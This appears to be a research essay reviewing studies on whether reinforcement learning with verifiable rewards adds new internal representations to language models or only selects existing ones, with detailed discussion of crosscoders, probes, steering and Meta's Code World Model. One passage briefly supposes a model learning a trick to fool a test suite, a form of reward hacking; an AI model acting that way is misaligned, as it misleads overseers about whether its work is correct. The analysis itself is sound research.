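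It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to training. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that an unnamed internal OpenAI model wrote the paper, so outsiders can't sample its base model on the same problem. Training may or may not have been necessary, as a simple calculation shows. If a proof has 1,000 steps and its outline is already known, a model that gets 99% of steps right completes it about once in 23,000 attempts. If training raises the rate to 99.9%, the model succeeds more than one time in three. But the untrained model would succeed 99.9% of the time if a perfect checker examined each step and allowed it three tries. Checking at run time can therefore substitute for training, at least for the routine parts.

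Checking matters in practice. In October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts from the same collection, none of them formalized, after a sign error was discovered. Lean would have rejected any claimed proof that ω is 2, no matter how many experts expected one, so the model and checker together track the mathematics even where the model alone might not. But a checker can only reject proofs, not supply ideas such as turning a question about matrices into one about lists. A search can find such an idea only if the model gives it a reasonable probability, which may come from pretraining, reinforcement learning or both.

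### Why elicitation can still change what an output tracks

Suppose the base model, given the earlier function named "median" whose code computes the mean, predicts the output from the name in 80% of samples and by tracing the code in the other 20%. RLVR then raises the share of tracing to 95%. Pass@64 is practically 100% before and after, so RLVR has only elicited an ability the model already had. The trained model's output does depend on what the code does more often. If a researcher corrects the code so that it computes the median, the trained model's answer changes in 95% of samples, compared with 20% for the base model.

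A model can learn something new without its outputs coming to depend on the facts of the problem. For example, it could learn a trick for fooling a test suite that its base model would not have found in a million samples, and its outputs would then depend on what the grader accepts. Pass@k can't detect this difference because it only measures whether a model can produce a passing answer within k samples. Changing the facts of a problem can reveal it, and the same method would help with the puzzle of random rewards. If a researcher changes one number in a MATH-500 problem, a Qwen model that has learned to rely on calculation should change its answer, while one that has learned to retrieve stored answers should give the old one.

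## What reinforcement learning changes inside the network

Pass@k shows which problems a trained model can solve but not how it solves them, so researchers also compare its activations with the base model's. If training mostly selects among abilities the base model already has, the trained model should have the same features but use some more and others less. Strengthening the right features in the base model should then reproduce much of the gain. If training moves the model toward modeling the world, its activations should contain new or more accurate information about the state of the task, such as which squares of a board are taken, and altering that information should change its answers.

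The two readings can also overlap. If the base model already encodes what the misnamed median function does but answers based on the function's name, RLVR could make the answer depend on the encoded result without adding a feature or making any probe more accurate. Detecting this change would require altering the encoded result in both models and comparing how their answers change.

### How a crosscoder labels a feature

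A crosscoder gives each feature one direction in the base model's decoder and another in the tuned model's. Training sets their lengths by minimizing

Σ ‖a − â‖² + β · Σ f · ( ‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖ )

The first sum runs over the two models and measures how far each reconstruction â is from the real activations a. The second runs over the features and penalizes long directions, where f is how active a feature is and the d's are its two directions, one for each model. If the base model has no counterpart to a feature, a base direction would worsen the reconstruction and add to the penalty, so training shrinks that direction toward zero. If both models have the feature, both directions stay long.

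The normalized relative norm (NRN) turns this comparison into a number:

NRN = ‖d_tuned‖₁ / ( ‖d_base‖₁ + ‖d_tuned‖₁ )

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the direction's entries. If both norms are 3, the NRN is 0.5 and the feature is shared. If the tuned norm is 9 and the base norm is 1, the NRN is 0.9 and the feature belongs almost entirely to the tuned model. A value near 0 marks a feature that only the base model has. More frequent use of a shared feature can leave its NRN at 0.5.

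### Imitation adds many features, reinforcement learning few

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics data. One copy of each model learned to imitate a teacher's full solutions, and the other learned by reinforcement learning from whether its final answers were correct. Most features scored close to 0.5 under both methods. Imitation also produced a substantial number of features above 0.8, some close to 1, and left others near 0, which means the model had largely stopped using them. Reinforcement learning produced very few features at either end of the scale. The researchers found the same contrast in a Llama model.

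The contrast also appeared in behavior outside mathematics. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 78% before training, 30% after imitation and 76% after reinforcement learning.

These results favor selection, but *Delta-Crosscoder* warns that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to recover subtle shifts from fine-tuning, and a short run of reinforcement learning may cause shifts of this kind. The difference between the two training methods is more reliable than the low count of new features after reinforcement learning, since the same tool found many new features after imitation.

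Other methods give similar results. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, traced which attention heads (the parts of a network that move information between tokens) contribute to solving competition problems. During imitation training, more heads steadily became important, and most of them remained so. During GRPO, only a few became important at a time, and many lost their importance again as the reward fluctuated. The heads all existed before training, so what changed was which ones the model relied on. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) reports stronger and more varied activity along existing connections in several pairs of models, which is also a change in use.

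Shi and colleagues then tested whether particular features cause the gains outside mathematics. They took the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL-trained model got right on five question-answering benchmarks. They found 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger that were more active in the trained model on all five. Setting these features to zero made the trained models fail 14% to 46% of the questions. Setting them to a high value made the base models answer 12% to 56% correctly. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models had the knowledge but did not activate it.

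Shi and colleagues' choice of questions weakens this conclusion. The base model starts at 0% on these questions and the trained model at 100%, so any disturbance can only raise the base model's score and lower the trained model's. On a question with four options, a base model that switched to another option at random would correct a third of its errors. Half of the ten gains they report are no larger than that. Amplifying the same number of randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect is specific to the features they chose.

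### A feature for calling tools

The best example of something new comes from tool use. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to call tools in a fixed format. Their crosscoder divides its dictionary in advance into features that only the trained model can use, features that only the base model can use and shared ones. A feature is labeled RL-specific because of the section of the dictionary it belongs to, so the researchers had to check that the division reflected a real difference between the models.

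They did so by steering. Among the features reserved for the trained model, they picked the one that best separated tool-use text from general text and multiplied its activation in that model by 32. The share of responses that named an available tool rose by 65 percentage points. The 95% interval is wide, from 48 to 82 points, because they used only 40 prompts. With an ordinary crosscoder, they needed 33 features to reach a gain of 70 points.

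They also replaced the base model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction. The base model then named an available tool in 6.8% of responses on average, up from none, but it never produced the required format with any of the 48 crosscoders they trained. The most distinctive RL-only features responded to the tool-call template. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have added features for the format, while the choice of tool seems to rely partly on directions that both models share. Some of the 6.8% may come from the crosscoder itself, which was trained on 40,000 examples of tool use.

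So the claim that reinforcement learning only reuses old features is too strong, but the new feature concerns how to write a tool call. A response scores as correct if it names a tool listed in the prompt, even one that would not help, and a model can do that without representing what the tool does.

### Formatting first, arithmetic later

When a reward requires a particular format, changes in a model's formatting can be mistaken for changes in its reasoning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct only if its answer was correct and inside a set marker. They saved 13 checkpoints over 600 steps of GRPO and fitted one sparse autoencoder to activations from all of them, including the starting model, so each feature means the same thing at every checkpoint. A feature's drift is its average activation at the end of training minus its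 average at the start.

The drift was small and concentrated near the output. The largest change was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27 of 28. The features that grew most responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks, and the start of a new reasoning step. Those that shrank responded to the things named in the problem, units, and connecting phrases. About 86% of the total growth happened in the first 50 training steps.

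The researchers then added the directions of the growing features to the starting model's activations. They gave its answers a strict score, which requires the marker, and a lenient score, which ignores it.

| | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Uses the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model, steered | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

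Steering matched reinforcement learning on all three measures. Training more than tripled accuracy under strict scoring but added only 3 points under lenient scoring, well within the margin of error. The starting model often had the right answer but left out the marker.

A different group of features mattered for the arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered its lenient accuracy on school mathematics problems from 36% to 24%, while removing a group of formatting features changed it by less than 1 point. Holding the arithmetic features at a constant high value in the starting model recovered only 6 points of a gain of about 34. These features stayed active throughout a solution in the trained model but faded as the starting model wrote. This longer activity fits selection, in which training makes more use of old features. But because holding the features high recovered so little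 of the gain, the trained model must also have learned something about how to keep the calculation going.

Putting worked examples in the prompt is another way to check how much ability a model had before reinforcement learning. In a separate evaluation, examples raised that earlier model's score on school problems from 40% to 75%, almost the 76% that reinforcement learning reached without examples. On harder competition problems, examples raised the score from 36% to 45%, while reinforcement learning reached 61%.

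### Knowing when to use an old skill

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce a trained model's performance using its base model. They first sorted the sentences in the trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories with a very small sparse autoencoder. For each category, they found a direction that, when added to the base model's activations, made the base model more likely to continue as the trained model would. In the resulting hybrid, the base model writes the solution. Wherever the two models prefer different next tokens, the trained model's activations determine the category, and the hybrid adds the matching direction to the base model's activations.

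The share of the gain that the hybrid recovers is

(hybrid − base) / (trained − base)

On MATH-500, for example, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 61.1%, the hybrid 81.8% and the trained model 95.8%. The hybrid therefore recovered 20.7 of the 34.7 points that training added, or about 60%. The table gives this share for the four models that had only reinforcement learning.

| Base model | School problems (GSM8K) | MATH-500 | Further competition problems |
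|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 60% | 49% |

The average is about 76%, compared with 11% for five models that had learned by imitating written reasoning. One of those five, QwQ-32B, was trained with reinforcement learning after imitation, and its hybrid recovered only about 20%. When Venhoff and colleagues replaced the directions with random ones of the same length, the hybrid did worse than the base model, so the specific directions matter.

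The table shows that for the two larger models, about half of the gain on competition problems remains unexplained, more than the average suggests. These models may have learned something that the base model cannot do even when steered, or a handful of fixed directions may be too crude for harder problems. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

"When" may also include more than timing. The hybrid adds a direction at only 5% to 12% of tokens, but it uses the trained model at every token to decide where. Suppose the trained model rechecks a sum because it represents the sum as wrong. The hybrid would reproduce the check, and the method would count this as good timing, even though the timing depends on a fact about the calculation. A newly learned representation of errors could therefore be hidden in the part of the hybrid that the researchers call a heuristic.

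Zhang and colleagues' token substitutions leave the same gap, since the trained model chose the tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) also reports the reverse exchange, in which restoring the base model's choices at a small share of positions in the trained model's solutions reduced accuracy to the base model's level, and sometimes below it. Models with stronger reinforcement learning generally needed more exchanges in either direction.

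### A game with a known state

Researchers can list all 5,478 legal positions in tic-tac-toe and the best move in each, whereas nobody has a complete list of what a model should represent to solve a competition problem. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to train three small models to play tic-tac-toe. The strongest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, found the best move 8% of the time before training and 72% afterwards. In a version of the experiment that excluded every rotation and reflection of the test positions from training, it did almost as well on the test positions as on the training positions, so it had not simply memorized the answers.

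Nagar and Tan's probes found no more information about strategy in the model's activations after reinforcement learning than before, though they should have if training had given it a better model of the game. The probes were scored by AUC, on which guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. Probes for whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed scored 1.00 both before and after training. Probes for the strategic situation, such as whether the player has to block, scored 0.686 before and 0.684 after. A more flexible probe scored slightly higher but also found no increase.

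Training changed which information was most prominent. Whose turn it was explained 15% of the variation along the main axis of a middle layer's activations before training and 6% afterwards. On a two-dimensional map, the activations separated much more clearly by stage of the game after training. But the stage explained about 20% of the variation along the main axis of the raw activations both before and after, so the map may exaggerate this change. Nagar and Tan conclude that reinforcement learning changed which of these concepts dominate without adding or removing information about them.

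They also looked for the activations that determine the move. They made 100 pairs of boards that differ in the position of one piece and have different best moves. While the trained model was answering for one board, they replaced its activations with those from the other. Doing this in layer 25 of 28 made the model play the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without the replacement. Activations from an unrelated board transferred that board's move in only 12 cases, and the same replacement in three earlier layers had no effect. The late activations therefore contain information specific to the board, though by that layer it may be closer to a chosen move than to a representation of the position.

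The model improved a lot without encoding more strategy, and Nagar and Tan think it did so by making better use of cues that are plain in the prompt. When they drew the board with characters instead of describing it in words, accuracy fell from 73% to 44%, which suggests that the skill depends on the wording. The model also chose matching moves on rotated or reflected versions of a board only about 57% of the time.

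Another explanation is that the model works out the strategy as it writes. Nagar and Tan read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, and they acknowledge that this would miss a representation built later. In one solution they print, the model plans a forced win two moves ahead and picks the best move, but misstates which pieces are on the board. If the model was tracking the position accurately, it was not doing so in its written reasoning.

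### A world model that comes before the reward

Training on a reward may work better if the network already represents the state of the task. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues tested this in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025), using small transformers that solve Rubik's Cubes. Some networks first learned to predict the color of every square after a series of random turns. All of them then imitated shortest solutions and trained with GRPO, which rewarded them for solving the cube.

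The researchers kept the later stages the same and varied only the amount of training on predicting colors. On the small 2×2×2 cube, a network without this training solved 0.01% of cubes both before and after GRPO, while the best network with it went from 12.9% to 37.7%. Across 41 networks, how accurately a probe could read the cube correlated with the gain from GRPO at 0.80 on the small cube. On the full-sized cube the correlation was 0.35, but it rose to 0.84 when the researchers excluded the networks with the least accurate probes.

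The networks also used the representation of the cube that the probe found. Gupta and colleagues replaced the encoded cube with a different one and checked whether the network's next turn suited the replacement. It did so more often in networks that had been trained to predict colors. Showing that a network has a world model requires this kind of causal evidence, but here the representation came from direct training on the cube's state. The experiment links the representation's accuracy to how much GRPO then helps, but does not test whether GRPO improves that accuracy. If language models are similar, RLVR would increase their use of any world model they learned in pretraining, and would have little to build on if they had learned none.

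### How much training these results cover

For language models of up to 32 billion parameters, trained mainly on mathematics, the evidence favors selection in a broad sense, meaning that reinforcement learning mostly changes when, how often and for how long a model uses features it already has. This need not involve selecting a persona, because the features that grew most in these studies mark steps, operators and templates, and a model can start a new line for each step under any persona.

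The evidence against new representations of a task's state is weaker, because the methods could easily miss them. The autoencoder fitted to all 13 checkpoints can include features that a dictionary built from the base model alone would miss, but it left more than half of the variation in the activations unexplained, and that part could contain a new feature. Its drift measurements, like Nagar and Tan's probes, use activations at the last token of the prompt. Probes on raw activations need no dictionary, but they can find only the concepts that researchers test for.

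Longer training could also shift the gains from formatting toward reasoning. The 600-step run mostly taught formatting, and the model's reasoning improved clearly only when the researchers trained it for much longer. None of these studies examined a frontier model, which is much larger and is trained for longer on more varied tasks. Half of the gain in the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models is unexplained, which is a reason not to extend the result to frontier models. Researchers could learn more from tasks where they know the correct state at every step, including while the model is writing, and where they can alter the model's encoding of that state before and after training.

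## Program state in code models trained on execution

Computer programs are a task where researchers know the correct state at every step, because the computer can record it. Program state means the values of a program's variables and its position in the code at a given step. Take the misnamed function from earlier, which computes a mean:

```python
def median(xs):
    total = 0
    for x in xs:
        total = total + x
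    return total / len(xs)
```

Called on the list 1, 2, 3, 10, it runs as follows.

| Step | Line that runs | x afterwards | total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | total = 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | for x in xs | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | total = total + x | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | for x in xs | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | total = total + x | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | for x in xs | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | total = total + x | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | for x in xs | 10 | 6 |
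| 9 | total = total + x | 10 | 16 |
| 10 | for x in xs (nothing left) | 10 | 16 |
| 11 | return total / len(xs) | 10 | 16 (returns 4.0) |

The variables have the same values after steps 9 and 10, but the program goes back to the loop after step 9 and returns after step 10, so the state has to include the program's position.

As before, a model that relies on the function's name outputs 2.5, and one that tracks the program state outputs 4.0. But a model that tracks only the text might also output 4.0, by recognizing a familiar averaging loop without following the variables. Small edits to the code distinguish these three kinds of model.

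| Change | Goes by the name | Recognizes the loop | Follows the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Rename the function "average" | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Start with total = 4 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Use the list 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Only the third row distinguishes all three. Most published code does what its name and structure suggest, so ordinary test programs resemble the case in the last row.

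### Traces, outputs and tests

Execution training can use three different signals, though discussions often lump them together. In the first, developers run a program, automatically record each line and the variables as text, and train a model on that text with ordinary next-token prediction. At step 5 of the example, the model has to predict 3 as the new value of "total".

The second signal is a program's output. The model gets the code and an input and has to give the result, here 4.0. Researchers mostly use this task as a test. The usual benchmark, CruxEval, has 800 short Python functions. It also has a reverse version, in which the model has to find an input that would produce a given output.

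In the third, the model writes a program and receives a reward if the program passes its tests. Only this one is RLVR as developers have applied it to the models below. A model that writes a correct median function earns the same reward whether or not it could state the value of any variable as the function runs.

With the first signal, imitating the author also means tracking facts, because the "author" of a trace is the Python interpreter, and a function's name does not affect what the interpreter does. The most probable continuation of a trace is therefore also the true one, so a model can learn to track program state through prediction, without any reward.

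### Meta's Code World Model

*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes the largest openly documented test of this idea, a 32-billion-parameter model called Code World Model. The team first trained it on 8 trillion tokens of general text, about 30% of it code. Mid-training added 5 trillion tokens, of which 30% was execution traces and related data. The team then used supervised fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens, followed by reinforcement learning on software repairs, programming contests and mathematics. The model therefore learned to predict traces long before it received any reward. Meta has published the checkpoints after mid-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for noncommercial research.

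In the trace format, the model's input is the source code with a marker where execution starts. The model then alternates between writing the local variables and writing the next line to run, with two dots for any value that has not changed. Just before step 5 of the example, it would write that x is 2, put two dots for the list and the total, and copy the line "total = total + x". Next it would write that the total is 3.

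Most of the traces came from running over 120 million Python functions on inputs generated randomly and by a language model. The team also traced correct and incorrect contest solutions and the unit tests of real software projects. The incorrect solutions are useful because a trace of a faulty program is as accurate as a trace of a working one. The traces leave out global variables and effects outside the program, such as changes to files. The team also had another language model retell 75 million traces in plain English and discarded the retellings that ended in the wrong output. The remaining retellings could still contain mistakes in the intermediate steps.

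On CruxEval, the finished model wrote full traces that ended in the right output 88.0% of the time. It got 96.9% of the intermediate states and 96.5% of the lines exactly right. If a trace had twenty states and each had an independent 3.1% chance of being wrong, only about 53% of traces would be free of errors. The higher rate of correct outputs implies that either the errors cluster in a minority of programs or many of them do not affect the output.

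### What the traces taught

To find out what the new data contributed, Meta's team trained 8-billion-parameter models that differed only in their last trillion tokens of pretraining. Those tokens could include GitHub pull requests (records of code changes), execution traces, and records of software agents at work.

| Added data | Predicts outputs | Predicts inputs | Repairs real software |
|---|---|---|---|
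| None of the three | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| All three | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

In 8-billion-parameter models, training on execution traces raised output prediction by 29 points but left software repair unchanged. So a model can get much better at predicting what code does without getting better at fixing it, at least at this size. The team hoped that traces would also give reinforcement learning a better starting point, as learning the state of a Rubik's Cube did for small networks. The comparison does not test this, because the models were not trained with reinforcement learning.

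In *CodeAlchemy*, Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) also compared training with and without traces. They had a language model insert commands that print the program's state at chosen points in 1.3 million programs in 14 languages, then ran the programs to collect traces. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of mixed code data, with or without these traces. Adding the traces raised the score for overlap with the true trace from 0.75 to 12.10 out of 100 on their own trace-prediction benchmark, but raised output-prediction accuracy on CruxEval only from 38.5% to 40.8%. The effects on writing code were mixed, with accuracy falling from 42.7% to 40.2% on one set of Python problems and rising from 31.0% to 38.6% on another.

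Part of the gain on the trace benchmark probably comes from learning an unfamiliar format, since little of it carried over to CruxEval. Meta's much larger gain on CruxEval may have come from training that more closely resembled the test, because its traces also came mostly from individual Python functions and listed the variables at every line. Both comparisons show that trace training improves the prediction of execution, but not that it reliably helps models write programs.

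Meta also tested whether Code World Model could tell if a program ever stops. A finite trace cannot show that a program runs forever. On 230 programs, half of which never stop, the model scored 37% when it answered directly, below the 50% it would have got by always answering "stops". With written reasoning it scored 94%, the same as Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size. Training on traces of single runs gave it no visible advantage on this more general question.

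### Before and after the reward

*CWM* also reports CruxEval output prediction just before and just after reinforcement learning, with four ways of answering.

| How the model answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| In trace format, jumping to the return value | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| By writing the full trace | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| By reasoning in words | 83.3% | 94.3% |

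Scores improved only where the model wrote out its reasoning. If rewards for working code had given the network a better internal simulation of programs, the scores in the first two rows should probably have risen too, because there the model can't write out its reasoning. This fits the view that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to make better use of what it can already do.

This evidence is only suggestive. The team sampled ten answers per question after reinforcement learning but took the single most probable answer before it, and they changed the markers around the reasoning between the two stages. A third of the data during reinforcement learning came from the earlier fine-tuning mix and was used for ordinary imitation, which may have kept the trace skills steady. In a separate evaluation without reasoning, output prediction rose from 78.9% after mid-training to 83.4% in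 the final model, but the model went through both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in between.

In software repair, the reward also depended partly on whether failed patches resembled human code. A patch that passed all the hidden tests earned 1. A patch that failed earned 0 if it was similar enough to the one a human developer had written, and −1 otherwise.

### Where simulated execution fails

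Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, examined the model's mistakes. Some traces were too long because the model writes out the program state after every line. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, 4.1% of traces exceeded the limit of about 8,000 tokens.

Most of the other errors involved text strings. Strings made up 46% of the correct outputs on CruxEval but 73% of the wrong answers. To check that the programs with strings weren't just harder, Rahmani nested simple functions inside one another, so that each worked on the result of the last. With five nested functions, the model made no errors on numbers, lists or five other kinds of data, though Rahmani tested only ten examples of each. For strings, Rahmani kept only functions that the model handled well one at a time, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. Five independent steps at that rate would succeed about 79% of the time,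 but the model succeeded 25% of the time.

Rahmani attributes these errors to the tokenizer, which splits text into chunks that depend on the neighboring characters. The separator "-." is one token when it stands alone, but inside the string "a-.-.b" the same characters fall into different tokens, so a model asked to split the string at the separator has no matching token to find. This explanation fits the errors, but Rahmani did not retrain a model with a different tokenizer to confirm it. If it is right, the model is failing to represent the values themselves, and more practice with program logic would not necessarily fix that.

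Some errors came from lines with several nested operations, because the trace shows only the final result of each line. Rahmani rewrote failing programs so that each intermediate value got its own line, and accuracy on CruxEval rose from 85.0% to 90.4%.

The model showed a different weakness on long runs. Rahmani gave it programs that shuffled the values of five variables up to 128 times. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, usually because the model copied the wrong next line and then correctly computed its effect. When Rahmani supplied the right line at each step, the model still had the right values 90% of the time after 128 steps. Rahmani concludes that the model can carry state over long distances. But the current position in the program is also part of its state, and the model failed to keep track of it.

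### A debugger without a computer

A debugger lets a programmer pause a program, look at its variables and skip ahead. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict what a debugger would show. They fine-tuned Code World Model on 50 billion tokens of recorded debugging sessions, in which a random procedure chose each action. The actions include moving to the next line, stepping over a function call and jumping to a chosen line. In one example, if the debugger jumped to the last line, the model would have to predict a total of 16 without writing down the earlier values 1, 3 and 6.

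The fine-tuned model predicted the next state exactly in more than 90% of cases for each of the main actions. On CruxEval, it predicted a function's return value directly, skipping the intermediate states, with 77.9% accuracy, compared with 58.1% for the original Code World Model. When the prompt also identified the line that returns the value, accuracy reached 83.2%. Accuracy fell as the model skipped more states. This could happen because the network has to compute the skipped steps internally, or because shortcuts fail more often on long programs.

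This training also used no reward. Next-token prediction on machine-written text improved silent output prediction by about 20 points, whereas reinforcement learning on tests had left it unchanged. The comparison is somewhat unfair to reinforcement learning, because the debugging data included jumps of this kind and the rewards were for other tasks. But the gain shows that the original model had room to improve.

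Beck and colleagues found that most remaining errors were in the values of variables, while the models predicted the next line reliably. This seems to contradict Rahmani's result on long runs. The results probably differ because Rahmani's shuffling programs consist of many nearly identical lines, which make it easy to lose track of which line is running, while ordinary functions are shorter and more varied.

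The models can also propose inputs that would lead to a given state. Often more than one input would work (many lists have a mean of 4, for example), so any input that leads to the state counts as correct. The fine-tuned model succeeded on 66.5% of CruxEval functions.

### Right outputs and wrong steps

A model with no special training on execution traces may predict outputs well while following the steps badly. *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, mostly from 2025, on 60 programming problems, each with several working solutions written by different language models. The models had to predict the final outputs and also values in the middle of a run, such as a variable's value when a loop stops.

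GPT-5, prompted to answer directly, predicted every output of every solution on 84.6% of problems but answered only 19.0% of the questions about intermediate values correctly. Gao and colleagues call this "superficial execution" and take it as a sign that models rely on shortcuts, but that conclusion is premature. When they asked GPT-5 to reason step by step, its score on intermediate values rose to 64.9%. Claude 3.7, also answering directly, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 12.1% on outputs and 61.9% on intermediate values. A model that follows the steps that well seems unlikely to get the outputs wrong so often, so the two scores probably depend on how each model responds to the two kinds of prompt. The intermediate questions were also harder by design, because the researchers had language models pick the steps most likely to cause errors.

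Their other finding is more relevant to whether models track text. Models generally did best on solutions written by models from the same company. OpenAI's models, for example, predicted 98.2% of outputs correctly on code by OpenAI's models, compared with roughly 94% to 97% on all the code together. Two programs that do the same thing have the same outputs, so a model that tracked only program state would not be affected by who wrote them. The effect is small, so these models still seem to track execution, although the code's style seems to interfere.

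### Reading a robot's position from a network

Outputs alone can't show whether a model computed the state internally. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, made an early attempt to examine a model's internals. They trained a 350-million-parameter network from scratch on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a small grid. Each program came after five examples of a starting grid and the grid it should produce. The training text never included the intermediate grids. After training, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples.

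Jin and Rinard used probes to read three facts about the robot from the network's activations as it wrote each command: the robot's position relative to the start, the direction it faced, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. Their combined accuracy was 63.2% with a linear probe and 82.3% with the most flexible one. Accuracy rose late in training, along with the network's ability to write correct programs. So next-token prediction was enough to produce something like program state, even though the text included only the beginning and end of each run.

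The flexible probe may score better because it has learned to run the program itself, using activations that hold only a record of the starting grid and the commands so far. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the network's activations and trained new probes to predict where the robot would be if the commands had different meanings, for example if "move" turned the robot left and "turn left" moved it forward. If the activations hold only the record, a probe should learn the new rules about as easily as the old ones. If the network has already worked out the robot's real position, the old rules should be easier to learn. Probes did worse with the new rules, which is evidence that the network had already done part of the computation of the robot's position.

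They also tried to read future states from the network before it had written the commands that would produce them. The evidence for this is weaker. The most flexible probe scored 79.2% one step ahead and 77.3% two steps ahead. A baseline that is given the robot's current state and assumes it won't change would score 83.9% and 75.6%.

### Probing agents that edit real software

Coding agents work on programs far larger than Karel's, reading files, making changes and running tests over dozens of steps. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 such runs by two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2. They trained linear probes on the models' activations to predict whether the current code passes its tests, whether it parses, and whether an edit has broken something that used to work.

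The probes that predicted whether code passes tests reached an AUC of up to 0.83. Probes retrained on randomly shuffled labels fell to 0.5, no better than guessing. Probes trained on one benchmark also worked on the other, with a modest loss. The signal was strongest in the middle layers.

The shuffled labels rule out the possibility that the probe is so flexible it can fit anything, but they do not show what the probe is reading. An agent that has just run the tests has the results in its context, and the activations may simply encode those results. The agent's wording may also reveal that a task is going badly. Jin and Rinard's control is stricter because it keeps the same activations and tests whether they fit the true rules better than equally complicated false ones. Also, passing tests is a property of a whole program, whereas program state concerns the values at one step of a run, so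 a network could encode whether a program passes its tests without encoding its state.

Silva and colleagues also report that the probes predict the outcome of future edits up to about 25 steps ahead, which they call the agent's "latent programming horizon". For passing tests, the AUC at that distance was about 0.55 on one benchmark and 0.65 on the other. But the label stays the same until the next edit, and half of all runs contained at most two edits, so the program 25 steps later is often unchanged or has the same faults. A fairer baseline than chance would predict the future label from the present one, as Jin and Rinard did for the robot. The researchers note that they did not test whether the agents use the information the probes detect.

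### When an answer becomes usable

In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did test whether models can use the information in their activations. They gave models short Python programs whose answer was always a single digit, and applied a linear probe to each layer's activations at the end of the prompt. They also inserted those activations into a prompt that contained the question but not the code, and let the model's remaining layers produce an answer. This second method shows whether the model can reach the answer from that layer without further access to the program.

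In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe could read the correct answer an average of 10.7 layers before the model could use it, more than a third of the network's depth. For some programs, the correct digit was readable but never became usable, and the model answered wrongly. When the researchers inserted the early activations from these cases into one of the last few layers, the model gave the right answer 22% to 38% of the time. In other cases, the model reached a usable answer but lost it in later layers. Restoring the earlier activations corrected 47.8% of those errors on average.

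A probe can therefore find the right value in a network whose output is wrong, for more than one reason. Adding arithmetic steps mostly made the model lose answers it had already made usable, while nesting function calls mostly prevented answers from becoming usable.

Chen and colleagues also compared programs that use a loop with programs that have the same steps written out one by one. The answer became readable at about the same depth in both, but the model more often failed after that point on the written-out versions. In 69 pairs where the model favored the correct answer more strongly on the loop version, copying part of the computation in two late layers from that version to the written-out one closed 83% of the gap, compared with 30% when copying from an unrelated program. But the matched copy corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers. The experiment covers one model and tiny programs,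 but it identifies a failure to use program state.

### The missing measurement

None of these probing studies compares program state inside a model before and after training on test-based rewards. Jin and Rinard's network had no such training, and the other two studies examined finished models. That comparison would be the most direct measurement for code. Without it, we have to rely on the behavioral results from Code World Model.

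Meta's public checkpoints make a first attempt possible. A researcher could test the checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on many functions like the misnamed "median", with unusual starting values so that recognizing the loop does not help. The researcher would train probes to read the running total at each step and, as in Jin and Rinard's control, train a second set on altered rules. The researcher would then replace the encoded total of 16 with 20 and check whether the answer changes from 4.0 to 5.0.

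If reinforcement learning improves the model's representation rather than its reliance on that representation, the gap between true and altered rules should widen. Chen and colleagues' method could also show whether answers become usable at an earlier layer. The measurements should continue while the model writes its reasoning, since that is where Code World Model improved.

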